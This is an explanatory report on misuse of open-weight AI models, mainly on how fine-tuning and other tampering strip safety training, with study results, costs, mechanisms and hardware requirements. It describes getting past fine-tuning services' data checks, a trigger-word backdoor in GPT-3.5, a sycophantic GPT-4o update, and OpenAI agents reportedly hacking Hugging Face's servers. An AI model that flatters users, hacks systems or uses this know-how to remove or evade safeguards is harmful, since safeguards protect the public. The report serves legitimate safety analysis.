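# Misuse of open-weight AI models by mid-tier actors, and what safety spending at the frontier labs can and cannot prevent

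## What changes when a model's weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own computer and change. Most people instead use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, which they can reach only through a website or an app while the model stays on servers owned by its developer or a licensed cloud company. Developers of both kinds train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Someone who has a copy of an open-weight model can undo that training on a private machine, where the developer can't see it happen. People disagree about how much harm follows, who could cause it, and whether the money leading AI companies spend on safety does anything to reduce it.

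### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a very large calculation. Text enters as numbers, passes through layers of simple connected units, and leaves as a prediction of the next words. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the model makes mistakes. Amazon's Ergo model, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). The weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and some code to run them has the whole model.

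Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pre-training is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but has not been trained on when to withhold it.

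A model learns those lessons in post-training, along with much else. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then it has the model respond to prompts, scores each response, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It scores responses for safety as well as for correctness, helpfulness and whether users like them. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

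Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. This can cost a tiny fraction of what pre-training does. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Safety training is the same kind of operation, since it also adjusts the weights in response to examples. The refusal behavior it produces is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a developer cannot lock it separately, and anyone who can change the weights can change it.

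*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Models learn to refuse later in training, so a user who strips out the refusals would probably keep most of the knowledge.

### Five layers of protection

A developer can limit misuse of a closed model through refusals, filters, account checks, monitoring, and its power to patch or withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combine models with an interface, web access, content filters and other components. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users get the refusals in a form they can alter, but not the other four safeguards, which are part of the system.

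An open-weight model still refuses some requests if the user runs it unmodified, and Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove the refusals. A determined user can fine-tune them away. On a closed model, that user has to find a wording that gets past the safety training (a jailbreak), and the developer can respond by blocking it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make the job onerous. The refusal rates that developers publish are therefore a poor guide to the risk, because they describe the model as released, as OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) points out, and an attacker can use a modified version. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through a web service, and researchers have damaged safeguards that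 way, but the company runs the training and can inspect what the customer sends.

Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, but they also call such filters trivial to disable, since the user controls what runs on the machine. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it told developers and businesses in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some of them would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. A business may well do so to protect its customers, but someone planning an attack will not.

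Account checks and monitoring depend on a host that knows who its users are and can see what they ask. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case from 2026 in which people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic said that it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do none of this for a model running on somebody's own hardware. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) write in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that no outside organisation can limit or oversee the use of downloaded weights unless the user chooses to run them on someone else's infrastructure. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, for example, offers models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A host like this can check accounts and watch for abuse, but users can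 choose another host or run the model themselves. Licences have a similar weakness. Ergo's terms include an acceptable use policy, but Amazon would have to learn of a breach before it could enforce the policy.

The remaining layer is the ability to withdraw a model, and two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference. On 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's formal tests had missed the problem, although some testers thought the model felt slightly off. By Sunday 27 April the company could see what was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action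 from users.

In August of the same year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues drew this comparison, people were downloading the larger of the two models more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models. If the model had shown a fault like GPT-4o's, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded. At release, the company warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from the big hosting sites is still a significant barrier to casual misusers, while a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

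### Who publishes weights

People often call these models "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. According to Clubic's *Open source ou open weights*, it requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that the developer release the training code and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data themselves may stay private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the required information about data. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run a model and to tamper with it, which means changing its weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add harmful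 abilities. It matters more to researchers who want to examine the training data to understand why a model behaves as it does.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes. American companies have been adding to the supply, and Amazon (2026) compared Ergo at its launch with a field of rivals from several countries. The main families in early December 2026 were these:

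| Developer | Country | Family, with a recent release where known |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen (Qwen3.8) |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek (V4.1-Flash) |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi (K3.1 Pro) |
| Z.ai | China | GLM (GLM 5.3) |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral (Large 4) |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo |
| Google | United States | Gemma |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open; earlier, Llama |
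| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron (3 Ultra) |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss |

Developers also build new models on each family. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports more than 170,000 built on Qwen alone. Nobody keeps a central record of where all these models run or what people do with them.

### What openness is good for

The best-documented benefit is to research. Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 258 papers whose methods required access to weights and 137 that used closed models. They identified eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model so that it runs on less hardware. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, mostly require the weights. Only prompting, or studying a model's answers to questions,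 doesn't require them. Developers can also retire a version of a closed model, after which nobody can repeat the experiments on it. The study shows that access to weights permits a wider range of research, but it does not measure how much the science improved as a result.

A law firm that runs a model in its own building can keep its clients' files private because it sends them to nobody. Open models are also cheaper, but estimates of the difference vary. 凤凰网 puts their cost at about a tenth of the closed alternative in some uses, citing a web-design test in which GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2's list price was $4.40 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. In Mozilla's headline comparison, the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed model and is slightly less capable.

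Publishing weights also affects who controls the technology. Very few organisations can pay for pre-training, so if all models were closed, everyone else would depend on those few for access, prices and terms. Open weights let a poorer university or a small company start from a finished model and adapt it, for instance to a language that the large developers serve badly. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

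Openness can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack, so it used open-weight models instead. CBS News, which reports the episode, also describes a letter from that month in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories conceded that the risks were real but argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the debate as the signatories do, did not accept that open models make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

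### What a release adds

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, the web and other tools already allow. A model might give an attacker a good deal of uplift but add almost no marginal risk if an equally capable model has been available for download for a year.

OpenAI reasoned along these lines before it released gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the larger model for harmful biological tasks, as an attacker might, and compared the result with existing open models. On most tests, at least one of those models scored close to the fine-tuned model without any such fine-tuning, and OpenAI concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This argument is reasonable for one release but weaker as a policy for the whole industry, because each release raises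 the baseline against which the next developer measures. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments can compound to raise total risk substantially, even when each one looked acceptable.

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. 凤凰网 puts the lag at two to five months, and Hedlin cites a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills. During that time, at least, a closed model's safeguards may keep a new ability from people who would misuse it.

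A mid-tier actor is a group with some money and technical skill that can adapt an existing model but could not train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The term has no settled definition, but a criminal gang with a good programmer would probably count, whereas a lone beginner or a state intelligence service would not. Such a group does not need to get past the protections on a closed model if an open-weight one will do the job. It can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so spending on such safeguards at a few frontier labs, the companies that train frontier models, may do little to reduce this kind of misuse.

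## How easily does fine-tuning remove safety training?

Researchers have been testing this since 2023, and they have needed between ten and a few thousand training examples to remove safety training. Reported costs range from nothing to just under $200. Some researchers measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. Others have a second model grade each answer for harm, so a reply that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful scores low. Most of the figures below are of the second kind, so a harmfulness rate of 80% does not mean that the model refused the other 20% of requests.

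### Tests from 2023 to 2026

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights. The test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received a 5. Fine-tuning it on ten examples, each a harmful request with a harmful answer, cost less than $0.20 and raised that share to 88.8%.

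Llama-2-7b-Chat answered 0.3% of 330 harmful test requests before fine-tuning, 50.0% after fine-tuning on ten examples and 80.3% after fifty. Using a hundred examples did not raise the rate further. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had not just memorised answers. They now answered many kinds of harmful requests, which Meta and OpenAI had used thousands or millions of examples to train them to refuse.

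In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a model ten times larger. Llama 2 70B had been the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta had put a lot of work into the safety of the chat version. That version refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) before fine-tuning and five (0.6%) afterward. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to rent a single GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work) and generate the training examples. They withheld those examples and the exact method so that others could not easily copy them, and did not say how many examples they used. The model's scores rose from 62% to 63% on a broad test of knowledge and from 82% to 83% on a test of common sense. Refusals also fell sharply on requests to infringe copyright, a subject the training examples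 did not cover.

The cost then dropped. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from two sizes of Meta's next model, Llama 3. The version with 8 billion weights took five minutes and less than $0.50, and the version with 70 billion took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. The smaller version could also be done in half an hour on a free cloud service. The paper estimates that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to a few minutes in 2024. The result can be a file of under 100 megabytes that other people attach to their own copies of the model, so they don't have to repeat the training.

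DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, came out in January 2025. Within weeks, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported fine-tuning tests done for the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, though people sometimes cite the results as tests of R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights. They used 3,000 examples, half of them harmless. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all closed models, through the developers' own services. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost everything, and none had a harmfulness score above 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. The researchers did not report what the fine-tuning cost. They read the fine-tuned Llama's answers to check that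 it still worked properly, and found that most were detailed and some still included reasoning.

In OpenAI's pre-release study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (August 2025) reduced the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving its abilities on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They say this took only mild adjustment of the training settings, but they don't report how many examples they used or what it cost. They assume an attacker with a computing budget of around seven figures in dollars, but that budget covers the whole study, which also tried to make the model better at dangerous tasks. Since gpt-oss had gone through OpenAI's latest safety training, the result is good evidence that more recent methods of teaching refusal had not solved the problem.

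Each of these tests used only a few models and usually one method, so they leave open whether other models would have held out. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than about 8 billion weights. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and method, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully they complied with the request and how specific and convincing they were. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one method, including five to which other researchers had added defences.

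Taking the best of 40 trials favors the attacker, but a real attacker can also run 40 trials, and the choice of method made little difference. Among ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst result for each model was between 0.86 and 0.90, while the average over all the malicious methods was between 0.82 and 0.85. Scores before tampering varied more. One Mistral model started at 0.64, so it had little safety training to remove.

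Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials on two larger models, using only 64 harmful examples. Neither was more resistant than its smaller counterpart. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. But the largest open-weight models of late 2026 are far bigger than the models in these trials. Amazon's Ergo has about sixteen times as many weights as Llama-3-70B. There is no obvious reason why its refusals should be harder to remove, but the training would cost more, and little evidence has been published on models of that size.

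Some of the headline figures are also too high to take as typical. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) reports that fine-tuning five models of 3 to 8 billion weights on 300 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from under 9% to about 97%. But the training examples and the test requests came from the same collection. On a second measure of harmfulness, which runs from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.83 on that collection and about the same or a little less on two others, but only 0.41 and 0.31 on the remaining two. Fine-tuning made the models much less safe, but the size of the effect depended on the kind of request.

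Methods that involve no fine-tuning can now remove safety training too. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that the Financial Times used one in May 2026 to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. The newspaper gave examples rather than a refusal rate, so its test measures the effect less well than the academic ones do, but it shows that journalists could remove the safeguards. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that this used to take someone more informed and persistent. Google called the method a known technical challenge for all open models, and Meta declined to comment.

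### Why so little is enough

Since a model's knowledge comes from pre-training and survives safety training, an attacker only has to change how the model responds to requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists three reasons researchers have found why this is easy. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Its effects depend on a small part of the weights. Because pre-training involved so much more data, a model also tends to return towards its earlier behavior as soon as somebody trains it further.

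The explanation with the most direct evidence is what *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls shallow safety alignment. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each one based on the request and everything it has written so far. When an answer starts with "I cannot", it will most likely continue as a refusal, because such sentences usually do in the text the model learned from. Safety training can therefore achieve nearly its whole effect by making a few opening phrases very likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

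Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this on base models, which have had no safety training. Forcing the models to start their answers with a stock refusal had most of the effect of safety training, without any change to the weights. The share of harmful requests that Llama-2's base model answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal phrase. For a base model from Google's Gemma family, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

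They then compared the safety-trained models with the base models word by word. They took a set of harmful answers and asked, at each position in an answer, how differently the two models would predict the next token. The measure is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

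Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over every possible next token. The two $p$'s are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model assign to that token. If the models make identical predictions, $D_k$ is zero. $D_k$ was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model would continue it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from almost nothing to more than half.

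Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tested it along the way. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two training steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and the safety training had been concentrated there, which explains why fine-tuning works so fast.

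Safety training mainly affects how a reply begins, because nothing in the usual process trains the model to refuse after a harmful start. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start by explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. When developers later score the model's own answers, nearly all its replies to harmful requests already begin with a refusal, so the model is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different start. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a process that changes the order of training and makes the model's resistance to continuing a harmful answer 2.7 times as strong between the answer's 20th and 100th tokens. That helps against users who supply the opening words, but further training by someone with the weights is harder to withstand.

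I would not rely on the shallow-alignment account for every model. Qi, Panda and colleagues studied small models from 2023 and 2024 that answered immediately. Models such as gpt-oss write out their reasoning first, so the opening words of the answer may matter less. Fine-tuning still removed their refusals, which the other two reasons could explain.

### Safeguards lost by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary sets of instructions and answers that a company might use to make a model more helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one dataset and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from below 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%, and to 18.8% with a third dataset that paired text with images. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports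 a similar decline in safety in Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and computer code. Hossain and colleagues also found a decline in safety, with little loss of general ability.

These effects are much smaller than those of deliberate tampering, and researchers are less sure of the cause. The model may forget some of its safety training while it learns something else. Training on examples in which the answer is always helpful may also make it more inclined to help with any request. Qi, Panda and colleagues think shallow safety training is probably part of the explanation here too, since a small shift in how answers begin would be enough to cause these effects.

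In Qi, Zeng and colleagues' tests, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where fine-tuning weakened safety training the most. The researchers give the example of a school that adapts a model as a tutor, trusts the original developer's safety training and never tests the result. The tutor might then give students harmful answers unrelated to their lessons. Some of the unsafe variants in circulation are presumably accidents of this sort, and criminals can benefit from them even if the people who made them don't know they are unsafe.

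### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues against restricting open weights, citing the 2023 results in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safety training of both a closed model and an open one. He sees fine-tuning as the underlying weakness, which a rule limiting only the distribution of weights would not fix. He is right that fine-tuning can undo safety training in closed models too. After fine-tuning on ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo was less safe than Llama 2, and in FAR.AI's tests the three closed models ended up above 80%, as did the open one.

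A company that runs a fine-tuning service can reject the training data, test the finished model, filter its answers or close the customer's account. It can also decide which models to offer; the Claude model that Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned was the smallest of its generation. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning need someone to control the process centrally, and nobody has that control over open-weight models.

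AI companies have not always screened fine-tuning well. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues uploaded 100 openly harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's check on training data flagged none of them, although GPT-4 gave every one the top score for harm when the researchers asked it to grade them. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that Google's service did not block harmful data before training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services did have checks, but the researchers got past both with uploads in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Anthropic's check was somewhat better, since it appeared to stop the version of the attack that had worked on OpenAI. Murphy and colleagues wrote that developers "barely seem to be even trying", and thought that a simple filter on the models' answers would have defeated all of these attacks.

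Better inspection of training data would still miss some attacks. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote ten training examples with no harmful content, which neither OpenAI's checks nor GPT-4 flagged. Training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Goel and colleagues tried a similar attack with 100 examples on the five newer models they tested, and the rates were only 4% to 23%. Newer models may be better at withstanding the attack, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Testing the finished model can also miss attacks. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained certain words. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and 63.3% of requests containing those words.

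An operator can also add safety examples to the data a customer uploads. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples. Adding them takes very little effort and prevents most of the increase, but nobody can require it of a person who trains a downloaded model at home.

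Qi, Zeng and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, which gave the company a chance to fix its service for all customers at once. Meta could not have fixed the copies of Llama 2 that people already had. So the weakness Gomes describes doesn't show that open and closed models carry the same risk, but it is a reason for frontier labs to spend more on their fine-tuning services, where the money can reduce misuse.

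### What refusal rates leave out

A model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong answers. Murphy and colleagues produced one version of the R1 model that refused only 1.7% of requests and had a harmfulness score of over 93%. These scores were better than those of the version they reported as their main result, but when they read the model's answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the quality had dropped considerably. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful result without any limit on lost ability, Qwen3-8B's score on the general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The model answered harmful requests, but would have been of little use to anyone who wanted correct information.

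This is why the better studies report general ability alongside refusals, and the loss of ability in those studies is usually small. But Lermen and colleagues measured ability with multiple-choice questions, which cannot show whether a model could guide somebody through weeks of practical work. Automatic graders can assess whether an answer is specific and convincing, but Murphy and colleagues note that they are not good at assessing accuracy, so confident instructions with a mistake in the middle can get a high score.

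## What hardware, money and skill does it take?

The few dollars that researchers spent in those tests paid only for removing refusals. An attacker also needs a machine to run the model, and may need to improve the model at a harmful task it does poorly. These costs differ enormously, and not every attacker has to pay all of them.

### Memory

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in memory. The space they take up depends on how many there are and how precisely the computer stores each one:

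$$\text{memory in GB} = \frac{\text{billions of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

Developers often release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, cuts this to 4 GB. At 4 bits, a model with 120 billion weights takes 60 GB and a model with a trillion takes 500 GB.

Rounding reduces accuracy less than one might expect. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with about 30 billion weights. The formula gives 60 GB for it at 16 bits, and published figures range from over 55 GB (attributed to Meta in Raj's *Muse Glimmer*) to 64 GB (Digital Trends' *Meta's new AI model runs entirely offline*). According to Digital Trends, a compressed version for machines with 32 GB loses 0.2% of the model's accuracy, and a smaller one for 24 GB loses 1%. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local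 AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, estimates that 4-bit copies usually score one to three points lower on a general index of ability. It also describes a copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash whose maker fit 284 billion weights into 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits per weight, by rounding most of them very coarsely and keeping the most sensitive ones at 8 bits. That copy loses somewhat more accuracy, but it runs on a laptop.

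A graphics card's memory has to hold a cache as well as the model's weights. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, and it grows as the text gets longer. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, allowed about 6.6 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and another 2 GB for the software. On those assumptions, a 24 GB card can run a 4-bit model with up to about 27 billion weights, and a 32 GB card can run one with about 40 billion. But models that reason before they answer can average 20,000 tokens, and the cache then takes about 15 GB. That would reduce the larger card's limit to roughly 25 billion weights, although developers have ways of shrinking the cache. An agent (a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools) also needs a large cache, because it has to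 keep track of what it has already done.

### Speed, and models that use only some of their weights

A chip reads every weight it is using from memory each time it produces a token, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model runs. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which takes up 38 GB at about 4 bits per weight. A high-end Apple laptop chip that reads 400 GB a second can produce 10 or 11 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with much faster memory, produces about 90 tokens a second.

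Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Their developers divide most of the weights into groups, called experts, and train a small router to choose a few groups each time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion per token. This makes the model faster, but the computer still has to keep all the weights in memory, because the router may choose different groups for the next token and fetching them from a disk would be slow. *OpenJarvis* (2026) measured the speed of models with and without this design on a $1,999 desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-120B, which has it, produced 16.7 tokens a second. Qwen3.5-27B, which is less than a quarter of the size but uses all its weights for each token, produced 7.0.

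Some people keep part of a model outside fast memory and accept the delay. In a personal blog post, *Kimi K2.6, Qwen, and Gemma 4*, dsebastien claims that a model with a trillion weights can run this way on a Mac with 96 GB of memory. I would treat that as showing the method is possible rather than practical, since Epoch AI warns that such techniques tend to slow a model considerably.

Someone who isn't in a hurry needs only very modest equipment. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) ran a 27-billion-weight model on two ordinary computers whose graphics cards had too little memory to hold it. A desktop machine from 2022 produced 2.36 tokens a second, and a laptop-class machine from 2018 produced 0.62. Over an eight-hour night, the first machine would produce about 68,000 tokens and the second about 18,000. This is enough to write several long documents, but an agent that has to try something, read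 the result and try again would take days to do a job that a faster machine finishes in an hour or two.

### What fits on which machine

The prices below are from *OpenJarvis* and date from May 2026, except the gaming card's, which is from Epoch AI and dates from August 2025. They may be low for the end of 2026, since AI demand had already driven up memory prices by August, according to Digital Trends.

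| Machine | Memory | Price | Examples of models that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range graphics card or small desktop | 16–24 GB | $599–$999 | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Top gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | under $2,500 | Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer |
| Compact desktop (AMD Ryzen AI Max) | 128 GB | $1,999 | gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-Super-120B |
| Workstation card (Nvidia RTX 6000 Pro) | 96 GB | $8,900 | gpt-oss-120b |
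| Rented server with eight H100 chips | 640 GB | by the hour | GLM-5.2, Ergo |

The models in the second and last rows have to be in 4-bit form. Even the server is too small for the largest models. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion weights, which would take 850 GB at 4 bits each.

Phones are less capable than any of these. An 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight would use 4 GB, which many phones can spare, and Google's smallest Gemma 4 models run on a phone with no network connection. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about AI, claims that one of these models matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024. He bases this on a single old coding test, which is weak evidence for other tasks. Phones also have less memory for the cache, so they are poorly suited to running an agent on a long task. Laptops have a milder version of this limit. According to the Hugging Face article,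 output on Apple's best laptops slows by 30% to 50% once the text passes about 10,000 tokens.

### How far local models trail

Epoch AI's 2025 study estimated how long it takes for the best performance available anywhere to reach a single gaming card. It compared the scores over time of the best open-weight models that fit on such a card with those of the best models of any kind. The models that fit on the card trailed by an average of 6.3 months on a general index of ability, 7.4 months on GPQA, 7.3 months on a broad test of knowledge, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI summarised the lag as 6 to 12 months, but cautioned that it may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests. The wider gap on LM Arena is consistent with this, since people there judge answers to their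 own questions.

Epoch AI had not updated the estimate by late November 2026, judging by its *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject. Its newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, including many that are much too large for a gaming card. In May, it put open-weight models overall an average of four months behind the best closed models.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that the estimate still holds, at least for reasoning and coding. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 on the company's index, about eight months after GPT-5 came out. The comparison used GPT-5's medium setting, which is not its strongest. In the same tests, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 points and GLM-5.1, then the best open-weight model, scored 51.

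By August the gap between small and large open-weight models had nearly closed on that index. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) puts the model one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have about 28 and 63 times as many weights. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) had forecast that a gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, but on this measure it took much less time. In a November ranking that uses a different scale, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives Qwen3.8 27B a 303. The best model in its *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* scored 284, so a buyer who pays for more memory does not necessarily get a better model.

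Small models are weaker on factual knowledge, though. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which penalises made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 in April and GPT-5 scored −10. A version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights scored −30. Small models have less room to store facts, and Artificial Analysis found that longer reasoning did not close the gap. Users can make up for some of this by giving the model documents or a web connection. But on obscure technical questions, a model small enough to run on a desktop computer is probably further behind than its overall scores suggest.

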